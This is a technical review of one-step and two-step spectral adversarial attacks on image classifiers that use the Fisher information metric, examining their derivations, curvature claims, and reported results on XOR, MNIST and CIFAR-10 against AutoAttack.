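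The one-step spectral attack (OSSA) of Zhao and colleagues maximises vᵀGv among all steps of L2 length ε. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the best v must satisfy Gv = λv for some number λ, so v is an eigenvector of G, a direction that G stretches without turning. For such a v, vᵀGv = λε². The best choice is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, and the divergence it produces is about ½λ₁ε². (Zhao and colleagues write the constraint as ‖v‖² = ε, so their printed ε is the square of the budget.)

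The formula gives v and −v the same value, but one of them may move the input towards the decision boundary and the other away from it. Zhao and colleagues reverse the step if it doesn't raise the loss, which they compute from the image's label. Tron and colleagues try both signs and keep the one that gives the originally predicted class the lower probability. Their rule doesn't use a label, so it also works on random inputs.

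G is large. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 entries, it has about 23 billion entries of its own. Zhao and colleagues avoid building it by using power iteration, which needs only the product of G with a vector:

1. Start with a random vector η of length 1.
2. Compute Gη as Σ pᵢ (gᵢ · η) gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for class i.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

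Each round multiplies the part of η along the top eigenvector by λ₁ and the other parts by smaller eigenvalues. If the second eigenvalue is half the first, ten rounds shrink the other parts about a thousandfold relative to the part along the top eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, power iteration took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 seconds for a full decomposition of G. On ImageNet, where the full decomposition was intractable, power iteration took 48 seconds. Estimating the sum over classes from random draws, about a fifth as many as there are classes, reduced this to about 3 seconds.

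*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the top eigenvector of G exactly from a much smaller matrix. The vectors √pᵢ ∇log pᵢ form the columns of a matrix M, so that G = MMᵀ. The smaller matrix MᵀM has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G, and multiplying the top eigenvector of MᵀM by M gives the top eigenvector of G. For CIFAR-10, this replaces a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with a 10 × 10 one.

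The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, also indicates how vulnerable an input is. Zhao and colleagues searched for the shortest successful perturbation for each of 800 randomly chosen images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that its length fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of λ₁.

However, the step that changes the probabilities most may need a larger budget to change the predicted class than another step would. Suppose a network with two inputs gives four classes the probabilities 40%, 35%, 12.5% and 12.5%. It computes these from scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. Raising the first input by 1 adds 1 to the score of class 3 and subtracts 1 from that of class 4. Raising the second input by 1 adds 0.5 to the score of class 2 and subtracts 0.5 from that of class 1. G has eigenvalues of 0.25 for the first input and 0.19 for the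 second, so OSSA changes the first. Class 3 or class 4 then overtakes class 1 only at a budget of 1.16, whereas changing the second input makes class 2 overtake it at 0.13.

When the network classifies a test image confidently and one rival class has most of the remaining probability, OSSA should hardly differ from an ordinary gradient step. The formula for G implies that its top eigenvector and the loss gradient then both lie almost along the gradient of the score difference between the two leading classes. The two methods can differ more on inputs where several classes have similar probabilities.

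### Directions that leave the output unchanged

A step in most of the independent directions of the input space has zero length under the Fisher metric G. G is a sum of C terms, one per class, and each term measures change along a single direction, ∇log pᵢ. These C directions are linearly dependent, because Σ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ = 0. The rank of G, which is the number of independent directions in which a step has nonzero length, is therefore at most C − 1, as *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) proved. For a network that classifies the ten MNIST digits, G has rank at most 9 in an input space of 784 dimensions. The kernel of G then has at least 775 dimensions, and a short step within it leaves the class probabilities unchanged to first order.

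A longer straight step in a kernel direction generally changes the output, because the kernel changes direction as the input moves. A path that follows the kernel at every point leaves the output unchanged. Where the rank of G is constant, such paths form smooth surfaces called leaves, which fill the space without crossing. With two inputs and two classes, the kernel leaves are curves of constant output probability, like contour lines on a map.

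Transverse leaves run at right angles to the kernel, like paths that go straight up or down a slope. An attack gains nothing by moving along a kernel leaf, so it should stay on a transverse one. With more than two classes, transverse leaves may not exist, but they do if the network satisfies the Frobenius condition. Roughly, this condition requires that swapping the order of two small steps in different transverse directions changes the endpoint only in a transverse direction.

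Grementieri and Fioresi proved that networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and a softmax output satisfy this condition wherever G has constant rank. Such a network divides the input space into regions where every score is a linear function of the input. Within a region the scores have constant gradients, so the transverse directions at every point are combinations of the same gradient differences. The transverse leaf is therefore flat inside a region, with at most C − 1 dimensions, and can bend only where it passes into another region.

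They also explored the leaves of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. Moving step by step from a test digit along kernel directions, they obtained images that looked like noise to a person but that the network still classified as the original digit with high probability. Moving along transverse directions, they could turn one test digit into another, but they could not turn a noisy image into a clean one. Even after 10,000 steps, the path ended at a noisy version of the target. They concluded that all the digits lie on a single transverse leaf and that other leaves contain noisier images.

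If they are right, an attack that stays on its transverse leaf searches a different set of images when it starts from noise than when it starts from a digit. The evidence comes from only a few paths, and the algorithm takes straight steps of length 0.1 without correcting for drift off the leaf. The network was also only partly trained, because G shrinks towards zero on the data as training finishes, and its rank is then no longer reliably constant. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that the points where the rank changes have zero volume in the input space, so the theory of leaves holds at nearly every random input. The paper also reports that training data lie close to these points on average, which makes the theory least secure near the data.

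### The two-step spectral attack

OSSA follows the direction that is most sensitive at the starting point, even though the most sensitive direction may have changed by the end of the step. Tron and colleagues treat it as an approximation to a better attack. They look for the endpoint within L2 distance ε of the input that is furthest away under the Fisher metric. The path to it is a geodesic, a curve that is as short as possible under that metric, and it generally looks bent in ordinary pixel space. Computing geodesics means solving a differential equation again for every candidate endpoint, which is too expensive. OSSA replaces the geodesic with a straight line in its initial direction, and the two-step spectral attack (TSSA) uses two straight pieces:

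1. Compute the top eigenvector of G at x. Give it a length of 0.6ε and the sign that lowers the probability of the predicted class more. This is v.
2. Compute G again at x + v and take its top eigenvector w, with a length of 0.4ε.
3. If w points backwards relative to v, reverse it.
4. Return x + v + w.

The published algorithm accepts any split of the budget, and the experiments use 60% and 40%. Its most computationally demanding step is calculating the gradient of every output probability at both x and x + v. Tron and colleagues expect this computation to limit the attack on large networks.

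The fixed length of w is a simplification. The original problem requires only that the endpoint lie within ε of the input, ‖v + w‖ ≤ ε, while TSSA requires ‖w‖ ≤ ε − ‖v‖. By the triangle inequality, two steps of 0.6ε and 0.4ε never end more than ε from the input, so TSSA always stays within the budget, but it uses the whole budget only if the path is straight. If the path turns by 30 degrees, the endpoint is 0.97ε from the input, and if it turns by 90 degrees, 0.72ε. After a 90-degree turn, the original condition would allow a second step of 0.8ε, twice as long as the one TSSA takes. The simplification therefore shortens the second step most when the sensitive direction turns most sharply, even though a second step should be most useful then.

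It also makes the calculation much easier. With the original condition, w is not an eigenvector, and finding it requires a numerical search for the right Lagrange multiplier. Because the original problem maximises the Fisher length of w alone, the best w is a step of 1.6ε straight back through the starting point if the sensitive direction has not changed. The shorter limit on w and the rule against reversing in step 3 exclude this unwanted solution.

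### Where the curvature tensor enters

Tron and colleagues also derive a formula intended to show how curvature affects the second step. It uses normal coordinates, in which geodesics from x become straight lines and distances near x are the ordinary ones. If the metric is curved, those distances become inaccurate further from x. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, two paths that leave the north pole in slightly different directions are closer together after a distance r than they would be on a flat surface. The ratio is sin(r)/r, and its square is approximately 1 − r²/3. The same factor of 1/3 appears in the general expansion,

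wᵀG(x + v)w ≈ ‖w̄‖² + ⅓ w̄ᵀR_v w̄.

Here w̄ = Pw is the second step in normal coordinates, and the matrix P converts pixel changes into these coordinates. Tron and colleagues construct P from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G at x. R_v comes from inserting the first step v twice into the Riemann curvature tensor, the standard measure of a metric's curvature. With the simplified budget, the best w is the top eigenvector of Pᵀ(I + ⅓R_v)P.

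The formulas imply, however, that this correction does not turn the attack at all. The curvature tensor has a symmetry that makes R_v zero in the direction of v, so v remains an eigenvector with its old eigenvalue λ₁. Another direction could replace it only if the curvature made that direction more sensitive, and the Fisher metric has the wrong curvature for that. If each probability pᵢ is replaced by zᵢ = 2√pᵢ, the squares of the zᵢ add up to 4, so every possible output lies on a sphere of radius 2. The squared Fisher length of a short step, Σ (dpᵢ)²/pᵢ, becomes Σ (dzᵢ)², the ordinary squared distance on that sphere. Where G has its full rank of C − 1, small pieces of a transverse leaf have the same internal distances as pieces of the sphere. (This uses a fact noted by Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, that the network carries the metric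 on its output probabilities back to the input.)

With three or more classes, the internal curvature of a full-rank transverse leaf is therefore 1/4, the curvature of a sphere of radius 2, for every network and input. This positive curvature shrinks distances at right angles to v, as in the north pole example, and leaves λ₁ the largest eigenvalue. The formula thus gives a second step parallel to the first, so the two steps are equivalent to one longer step.

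When TSSA turns, it does so because step 2 recomputes G at x + v. The sphere of output probabilities is the same there, but the network may relate pixels to probabilities differently. The formula leaves out this difference because it keeps P at its value for x. The turn therefore comes from the bending of the most sensitive directions in ordinary pixel space. If TSSA fools a network more often than OSSA, that is evidence for the effect of this bending, not of the tensor R.

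### The two-class case

With two classes, the whole construction reduces to gradients. Let p be the probability of the first class and J the row of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. The second class has probability 1 − p and derivatives −J, so

G = p · JᵀJ/p² + (1 − p) · JᵀJ/(1 − p)² = JᵀJ / (p(1 − p)).

This matrix has rank 1 unless J is zero. Its only sensitive direction is the gradient of p, with eigenvalue ‖J‖²/(p(1 − p)), and every direction orthogonal to it is in the kernel. So OSSA is a single step along the gradient of p, and TSSA is two gradient steps with the direction recomputed in between. The factor p(1 − p) changes the Fisher length of the step but not its direction. If J is zero, as it may be at a saddle point between two regions of each class, G is also zero and neither attack has a direction to follow.

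The transverse leaves are now curves. A curve has no internal curvature, because distances along it are the same as along a straight line, so the tensor R is zero. The leaves can still have extrinsic curvature, which describes how a leaf bends within the surrounding space. Tron and colleagues measured it for a small smooth network with two inputs that had learned XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. They moved each point by a millionth of a unit along its transverse leaf and recorded how far the gradient direction rotated. The bending was strongest near the centre of the unit square. For a network that had learned OR, whose 0s and 1s can be separated by a single straight line, the kernel leaves were almost straight.

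A simple formula behaves like the XOR network. Suppose the score for "both inputs on the same side of ½" is a positive multiple of (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). A sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax, converts this score to a probability. The decision boundary then consists of the lines x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½. From the point (0.7, 0.6), the nearest boundary point is 0.1 directly below, but an attack that follows the gradient also moves 0.5 to the left for every 1 it moves down. With a budget of 0.11, OSSA stops at (0.651, 0.502), just short of the boundary. TSSA first moves to (0.670, 0.541), then turns 13 degrees towards the boundary and crosses it, ending at (0.660, 0.498).

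| Path from (0.7, 0.6) | Smallest budget that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|
| Straight to the nearest boundary point | 0.100 |
| Along the transverse leaf | 0.104 |
| TSSA | 0.108 |
| OSSA | 0.112 |

The budgets at which TSSA succeeds and OSSA fails range only from 0.108 to 0.112. Even an attack that followed the leaf exactly would need a budget larger than the distance to the boundary, because the steepest path there is not the shortest.

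In a two-class ReLU network, unlike in this smooth example, the gradient direction is constant within each linear region, so OSSA and TSSA end at the same point unless the first step of TSSA enters another region. With more classes, the most sensitive direction can change within a region because G also depends on the probabilities, but the direction stays within the same flat leaf.

For the two-dimensional case, Tron and colleagues also describe a shortcut that rotates v by the measured angle to obtain w. As printed, it sets ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² = ε², which would be correct for steps at right angles. If the first step is 0.6ε, the second is 0.8ε, and two nearly parallel steps would move the input by up to 1.4ε, making a comparison with OSSA unfair. The algorithm in the 2024 version avoids this problem by limiting the second step to 0.4ε.

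### Later attacks and defences based on the metric

Recent work has mostly used the top eigenvectors of G rather than the curvature of its leaves. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses them to attack a network that the attacker cannot inspect. It constructs the perturbation on a substitute network, giving more weight to directions with large eigenvalues, and derives conditions under which the two networks share their most sensitive directions. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) measures robustness by the largest eigenvalue. Since this eigenvalue describes only short steps, it can miss a more distant boundary in a direction where the output at first hardly changes. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (2026) studies the leaves themselves and extends the theory to places where their dimension changes.

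Wei and colleagues use the metric for defence, by training networks on images perturbed along the top eigenvector. They want to avoid pseudo-attacks, their term for perturbations that raise the loss but leave the predicted class unchanged. They report greater robustness than existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their algorithm departs from the derivation of OSSA in two ways. It moves every pixel by the full L∞ budget of 8/255, using only the signs of the eigenvector's entries, although the eigenvector is the best direction only for an L2 budget. It also has no rule for choosing between v and −v, so some training images may move away from the decision boundary, which would make the network more confident in its original answer.

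## One-step and two-step attacks tested on random points and on test images

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues compared the one-step attack, OSSA, with ordinary gradient attacks on digits and photographs. In March 2022, Tron and colleagues first tested the two-step attack, TSSA, on random points in a square, and later versions of their paper added test images. TSSA beat OSSA for most attack budgets, which Tron and colleagues attribute to curvature.

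### OSSA against a gradient step

The simplest alternative to OSSA is the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient of the loss. Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on LeNet-5 for MNIST, a shortened VGG network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 for ImageNet. For each attack, they searched for the shortest step that fooled the network, measured in the L2 norm with pixel values from 0 to 1.

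| Dataset | Average shortest step, gradient | Average shortest step, OSSA | Fooling rate, gradient | Fooling rate, OSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The paper gives no budget for these fooling rates. They probably measure how often the search found any successful step, so the average step lengths are more informative about the two attacks. OSSA's steps were 15% shorter on MNIST, 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 2% shorter on ImageNet. The differences on photographs are small, as expected from the formula for G for images that a network classifies confidently.

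With perturbations of fixed L2 norm, OSSA fooled 90% of images at a norm of 2.1 on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues also repeated OSSA in many small steps, recomputing the eigenvector each time, and compared it with repeated gradient steps. The idea of updating the most sensitive direction during an attack therefore predates TSSA.

They also tested whether perturbations made on one MNIST network fool another, with ε set to 2.0. Perturbations made on two ordinary networks fooled two adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average, while those made on the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 80.5% of the time. Perturbations always fooled the network they were made on, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% rate at a norm of 2.1. Perhaps these rates cover only images on which the attack had already worked.

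### Random points in the XOR square

For the XOR experiment, Tron and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 8 hidden neurons on random points from the unit square. They attacked 5,000 random points with L2 budgets from 0 to 0.5, and did the same with points from the central square [0.4, 0.6]², where the transverse leaves bend most. The training points were also random, so this experiment has no separate dataset to compare with random inputs.

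TSSA's gain over OSSA peaked at about "half a point" on the whole square and "almost one point" in the central square. These are presumably percentage points, although the paper does not define the term.

In the central square, the fooling rates of both attacks collapsed soon after the budget passed 0.1. Tron and colleagues explain that such budgets carry every point out of the square. The attacks fail because they cross two boundary lines instead of one, and XOR gives diagonally opposite quarters of the square the same answer. Leaving the square would not undo an attack by itself.

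The simple XOR formula used earlier, with a score proportional to (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), shows how this happens. Let u and v be a point's distances from the two boundary lines, with v the smaller, and let r be its distance from the centre. OSSA moves in a straight line and always spends its whole budget, so it changes the prediction exactly when

r · v/u < ε < r · u/v.

For the point (0.56, 0.55), these limits are 0.065 and 0.094. With a budget of 0.12, OSSA overshoots to (0.483, 0.458). Both coordinates are now below ½, so the prediction is the same as before the attack. TSSA's first step has length 0.072 and reaches (0.514, 0.495), just over one line. There it recomputes the direction, turns, and ends at (0.531, 0.450), still in the other class. For a point on a diagonal of the square, OSSA moves straight through the centre, so the two limits coincide and no range of budgets works.

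For uniformly random points in the central square, the next table gives rates calculated from the formula, not measured on the trained network. In the fourth column, OSSA can stop anywhere along its line.

| L2 budget | OSSA | TSSA | OSSA, free to stop early | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% | 64% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 52% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
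| 0.20 | 36% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The calculation reproduces the collapse after 0.1. TSSA also falls slightly behind at 0.5, which agrees with Tron and colleagues' qualification that it wins "for reasonable budgets". But the calculated gains are much larger than one percentage point, peaking at about 14 points in the central square and reaching about 7 on the whole square at a budget of 0.5. The trained network may differ from the formula, or "point" may mean a tenth of the 0-to-1 scale on which the paper plots fooling rates. The second explanation would put the measured gains at about 5 and almost 10 percentage points, much closer to the calculation.

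The formula also gives reason to doubt the comparison between the two squares. Under it, the central square is an exact copy of the whole square at one fifth of the size, so fooling rates on the whole square follow the same curve at budgets five times larger. The gain on the whole square would reach the same peak of 14 points at a budget of about 0.8, which the experiment did not cover. A higher peak in the centre could therefore arise simply because the tested budgets are larger relative to that square. The centre does stand out at an equal budget, however. With ε = 0.1, the calculated gain is about 7 points there and less than 1 point on the whole square.

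Much of TSSA's advantage in this example comes from overshooting less often. At a budget of 0.1, letting OSSA stop early raises its fooling rate from 72% to 94%, above TSSA's 80%. OSSA's direction is good enough for most of these points, but it has no way to choose its step length.

### Gains on digits and photographs

The 2024 version of the paper adds CIFAR-10 and a comparison with AutoAttack. For MNIST, Tron and colleagues used two networks, one with ReLU activations and one with sigmoids, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They attacked the full test sets, again in the L2 norm.

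| Network | Budget | OSSA | TSSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| | 1.0 | 30.9% | 34.9% | 38.6% |
| | 1.5 | 61.4% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| | 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| | 1.0 | 32.6% | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| | 1.5 | 59.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| | 3.0 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 42.8% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
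| | 0.4 | 67.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| | 0.6 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| | 1.0 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| | 1.8 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

On the ReLU network for MNIST, TSSA's fooling rate at a budget of 1.5 is 5.2 percentage points higher than OSSA's, a net difference of 520 digits out of 10,000. OSSA would need a budget of about 1.63 to match TSSA's rate, by interpolation between the published values, so adding the second step has the same effect as increasing the budget by about 8%. On CIFAR-10, TSSA's largest gain over OSSA is 5.3 points, at a budget of 0.5.

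Tron and colleagues describe three regimes on MNIST. At small budgets, the straight line approximates the geodesic well, and correcting it fools few additional images. At medium budgets, the correction matters and is still accurate, so TSSA does much better than OSSA. At large budgets, they say, the approximations behind both attacks no longer make sense.

The published rates suggest a simpler reason why the gain shrinks at large budgets: OSSA leaves few images for a second step to fool. On the ReLU network, OSSA fools 97.0% of the digits at a budget of 3.0, so no attack could gain more than 3 points over it. TSSA gains 1.5 points, equal to half of the images OSSA misses. At a budget of 1.5, TSSA's larger gain of 5.2 points equals only 13% of the images OSSA misses. On CIFAR-10, this share rises from 14% at a budget of 0.4 to 48% at 1.0, and is still 50% at 1.8. By this measure, the second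 step shows no sign of failing at any budget in the tables.

### Whether curvature causes the gain

Tron and colleagues conclude from the image results that the curvature of the network helps in building attacks. In his doctoral thesis, *The geometry of neural networks* (2025), Tron repeats the claim that the curvature of the transverse leaves can improve attacks. But TSSA differs from OSSA in more than one way, since it computes a new direction partway through the attack and travels less far in total whenever the path turns. Any attack that updates its direction would share the first advantage, with or without the Fisher information metric.

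The XOR experiment has only two classes, so the metric doesn't affect the path, and the experiment compares one gradient step with two. Its result is evidence that the gradient changes direction on the way to the boundary. This change in direction is the extrinsic curvature of the leaves, so Tron and colleagues are right in this limited sense, although the curvature tensor in their derivation plays no part.

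With ten classes, the top eigenvector can differ from the gradient, and the experiment needs a control that Tron and colleagues did not run: two plain gradient steps. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss at x, with the network's own prediction as the label. The control attack would be

x′ = x + 0.6ε · g(x)/‖g(x)‖, and then x″ = x′ + 0.4ε · g(x′)/‖g(x′)‖.

The control has the same budget as TSSA and splits it in the same way. Its gain over a single gradient step would measure the benefit of updating the direction, and TSSA's gain over the control would measure what the Fisher metric adds. The control also takes little compute, since it needs two gradients per image, while TSSA on ten classes needs the gradients of all ten output probabilities at two points.

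Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the eigenvector may have some advantage over the gradient in a single step, at least on MNIST. It is unknown whether this advantage remains after a second step. Their comparison of repeated OSSA with repeated gradient steps comes closest to the missing control, but it uses many small steps and different networks, so it cannot show how much of TSSA's 5-point gains comes from the eigenvector and how much from the second step.

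The comparison with AutoAttack gives some indirect evidence that repeated steps help a good deal on these networks, even without the Fisher metric. Three of AutoAttack's four component attacks take 100 gradient-based steps, and none of them uses the metric. On the ReLU network for MNIST, AutoAttack beats OSSA by 10.2 points at a budget of 1.5, and TSSA closes about half of that gap. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.6, TSSA closes about two thirds of the gap. The first extra step could therefore easily account for a gain of 5 points.

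A second control would let OSSA stop early, as in the XOR calculation. It would show how often OSSA fails because it cannot reach another class within the budget, and how often because it steps past one. This matters most on CIFAR-10, where OSSA's rate rises only from 93.2% to 95.8% as the budget grows from 1.2 to 1.8. Overshooting would produce such a slow rise, but so would images whose most sensitive direction leads away from the nearest boundary.

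In the published rates, TSSA gains more on the ReLU network than on the sigmoid network: 4.0 points versus 1.3 at a budget of 1.0, and 5.2 versus 4.4 at 1.5. One might expect the reverse if smooth bending of the transverse leaves were the main cause, since the leaves of a ReLU network bend only between its linear regions, whereas those of a sigmoid network can bend everywhere. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the experiment has only one network of each kind and the abrupt turns between linear regions may be large. But those turns are changes of gradient, which two gradient steps would also follow.

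According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *curvnetattack*, an index entry for the published code, the code includes an experimental attack that follows the true geodesic and is "very slow". This attack allows a more direct test of whether geodesics explain TSSA's advantage. If they do, it should beat both OSSA and TSSA at medium budgets, even on a few hundred images. The 2024 paper reports no fooling rates for it.

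The experiments also cannot show whether curvature helps more on random inputs or on data points. The XOR network has two inputs and eight hidden neurons, while the image networks have 784 or 3,072 inputs, ten classes and convolutional layers. Any of these differences could explain why the gain was half a point on XOR and 5 points on images. Tron and colleagues did not attack images of random noise, which would have changed the inputs but kept the same network. Their code has a "random" option, but it only shuffles the order of the inputs, so for an image dataset it selects ordinary test images.

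### AutoAttack at the smallest budgets

At the smallest budgets, TSSA fools more images than AutoAttack, by up to 2.5 percentage points on the sigmoid network for MNIST (at a budget of 0.8) and 3.7 on CIFAR-10 (at 0.1). AutoAttack searches far more thoroughly, so it should fool at least as many images as TSSA at every budget, and at medium budgets it does. Tron and colleagues take TSSA's lead at small budgets as confirmation that geometry can produce good attacks in very few steps. They add that AutoAttack's paper uses these small budgets. For CIFAR-10, though, the usual L2 budget is 0.5, and AutoAttack fools more images at both 0.4 and 0.6.

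Curvature probably does not explain TSSA's lead. On the sigmoid network, OSSA, which does not correct for curvature, also beats AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, by 12.6% to 11.0%. Over such short distances a single step is close to the best possible attack, so a thorough search like AutoAttack's should do at least as well. Since it does not, the two attacks are probably subject to different constraints.

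One such difference is the range of pixel values. AutoAttack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, as a real image requires. The published TSSA algorithm adds its two steps to the input without clipping the result, so it can push a black pixel below 0. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are completely black, and many others are close to white. Suppose every pixel were at one end of the range and the gradient were equally likely to point either way. Half of the squared gradient would then fall on pixels that AutoAttack cannot move in the useful direction, and AutoAttack would need a budget √2 times as large to change the loss by the same amount to first order. At larger budgets, AutoAttack's repeated steps could more than make up for this restriction.

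At equal L2 budgets on MNIST, AutoAttack's perturbations also usually have a larger L∞ norm than those of TSSA or OSSA, which fits this explanation. Tron and colleagues suggest that the larger norm may make the perturbations more noticeable to people. An attack that cannot use some pixels has to change the others more to reach the same L2 norm, although an iterative search might concentrate its changes for other reasons. Clipping the output of OSSA and TSSA to the valid range and comparing the three attacks again would show whether this explanation is correct. The effect should be smaller on CIFAR-10, because fewer pixels in photographs are at either end of the range.

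Misclassified images may also lower AutoAttack's fooling rate relative to TSSA's. AutoAttack attacks only the images that the network classifies correctly according to the supplied labels, and it returns the rest unchanged. If the experimenters supply true labels and count changed predictions, every image the network already misclassified counts as a failure for AutoAttack. TSSA attacks those images too, and it probably changes the network's prediction on many of them with small budgets, because misclassified images tend to lie near a decision boundary.

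The MNIST rates are evidence against this explanation. If AutoAttack skipped misclassified digits and these counted as unfooled, its rate could never exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, yet it reaches 100.0% on both networks at budgets of 3.5 and above. With rounding, that rate allows at most 5 unfooled digits out of 10,000, and a small convolutional network typically misclassifies about a hundred. If the experimenters instead counted wrong answers, the skipped digits would count as successes and raise AutoAttack's rate, which would make its low rates at small budgets harder to explain.

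On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack levels off between 97.3% and 97.5%, and TSSA overtakes it again at budgets of 1.4 and above. An undefended network should be fooled on almost every image at that point, so skipped images are a plausible cause. However, they could not explain the whole 3.7-point lead at a budget of 0.1, because a rate of 97.5% means that at most 2.5% of images were skipped. According to the README, the code runs the standard version of AutoAttack in the L2 norm. The cause on CIFAR-10 remains uncertain because the README does not specify which labels the code supplies or how it counts a fooled image, and the paper does not give the network's accuracy.

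AutoAttack can also miss perturbations that would succeed. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir) describes an attack that fools every CIFAR-100 and ImageNet image that AutoAttack fools, plus some others, in a fifth of the time. It is better at choosing which wrong class to target. This advantage is unlikely to matter on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the standard AutoAttack can try all nine wrong classes.

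In the journal abstract, Tron and colleagues name OSSA and AutoAttack as the methods for comparison, then claim that TSSA is more efficient at all budgets. In the published tables, the claim holds against OSSA but fails against AutoAttack at every medium budget. In their conclusion, they say more modestly that their main goal was to show mathematically how the geometry of the input space matters, rather than to provide an attack that outperforms the best existing ones.

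## Measured curvature near images and far from them

A second step like TSSA's helps only if the best direction changes on the way to the decision boundary. How much it changes depends on the network's shape around the input, which researchers have measured mostly around photographs and digits. Some of their evidence comes from comparing random perturbations with the best ones, because the difference depends on how flat the boundary is.

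### Random perturbations and flat boundaries

Suppose an input lies at an L2 distance ρ from a flat boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length ρ. Only the component of a random perturbation in that direction moves the input toward the boundary, and in d dimensions this component is typically 1/√d of the perturbation's length. A random perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest one, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this for flat boundaries and extends it to boundaries that curve only slightly.

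The factor of 55 is a rough guide for any single direction. Even if perturbations that point away from the boundary may be reversed, half of all random directions need a factor above 82, and one in twenty needs more than 880. Noise of a fixed length therefore changes few predictions. Noise ten times as long as ρ crosses the boundary about once in 66 million draws, and noise 55 times as long crosses it about 16% of the time.

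The result also covers attacks that are only partly random. If an attack can use the best combination of m random directions, the factor drops to √(d/m). With 31 random directions out of 3,072, or about 1%, a perturbation ten times as long as ρ is typically enough.

Curvature in the decision boundary can make random perturbations more or less effective. Suppose the predicted class fills a ball of radius 100ρ, and the input is inside it at a distance ρ from the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation leaves the ball after about 14ρ, because the surface curves around the input. If another class fills the ball and the input is just outside, almost no random perturbation of any length reaches it.

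Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature by finding, at each boundary point, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side of it. The radius of curvature is the smallest of these balls' radii, over all points and both sides. With 31 random directions in 3,072 dimensions and a guarantee that holds with 80% probability, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 1,200 times ρ. With a single random direction, the required radius rises to 17 million times ρ. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates them may still follow the √d rule.

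They tested the rule on 1,000 images for each of four networks: LeNet on MNIST, LeNet on CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet. When the attack was limited to a hundredth of the dimensions, its perturbations were on average 10.4 to 11.0 times as long as the shortest ones found, compared with a predicted factor of 10. Both lengths come from approximate searches, whose errors may partly cancel in the ratio. The test did not go below a hundredth of the dimensions, so the evidence for a single random direction is mainly the theorem.

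They plotted the boundary in planes that each contained a test image, its best perturbation and one random direction, instead of estimating the curvature numerically, which is difficult in so many dimensions. The boundary was nearly straight except at corners, where the boundaries with two different classes met. However, a plane with a random direction would rarely reveal a bend confined to a few special directions.

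### Predicting boundary distance from noise

A flat boundary also implies a relation between boundary distance and errors under noise. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise carries the image across the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−ρ/σ). An experimenter who measures μ can therefore estimate the boundary distance without running an attack:

ρ = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

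In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues give an example in 3,072 dimensions. If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise vector typically has a length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

They tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps while keeping the total change to the image within a limit. Most images were close to the predicted relation. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The attack could explain part of this deviation if it overestimated the distance.

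The prediction also applies only to the class whose errors the experimenter counts. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur.

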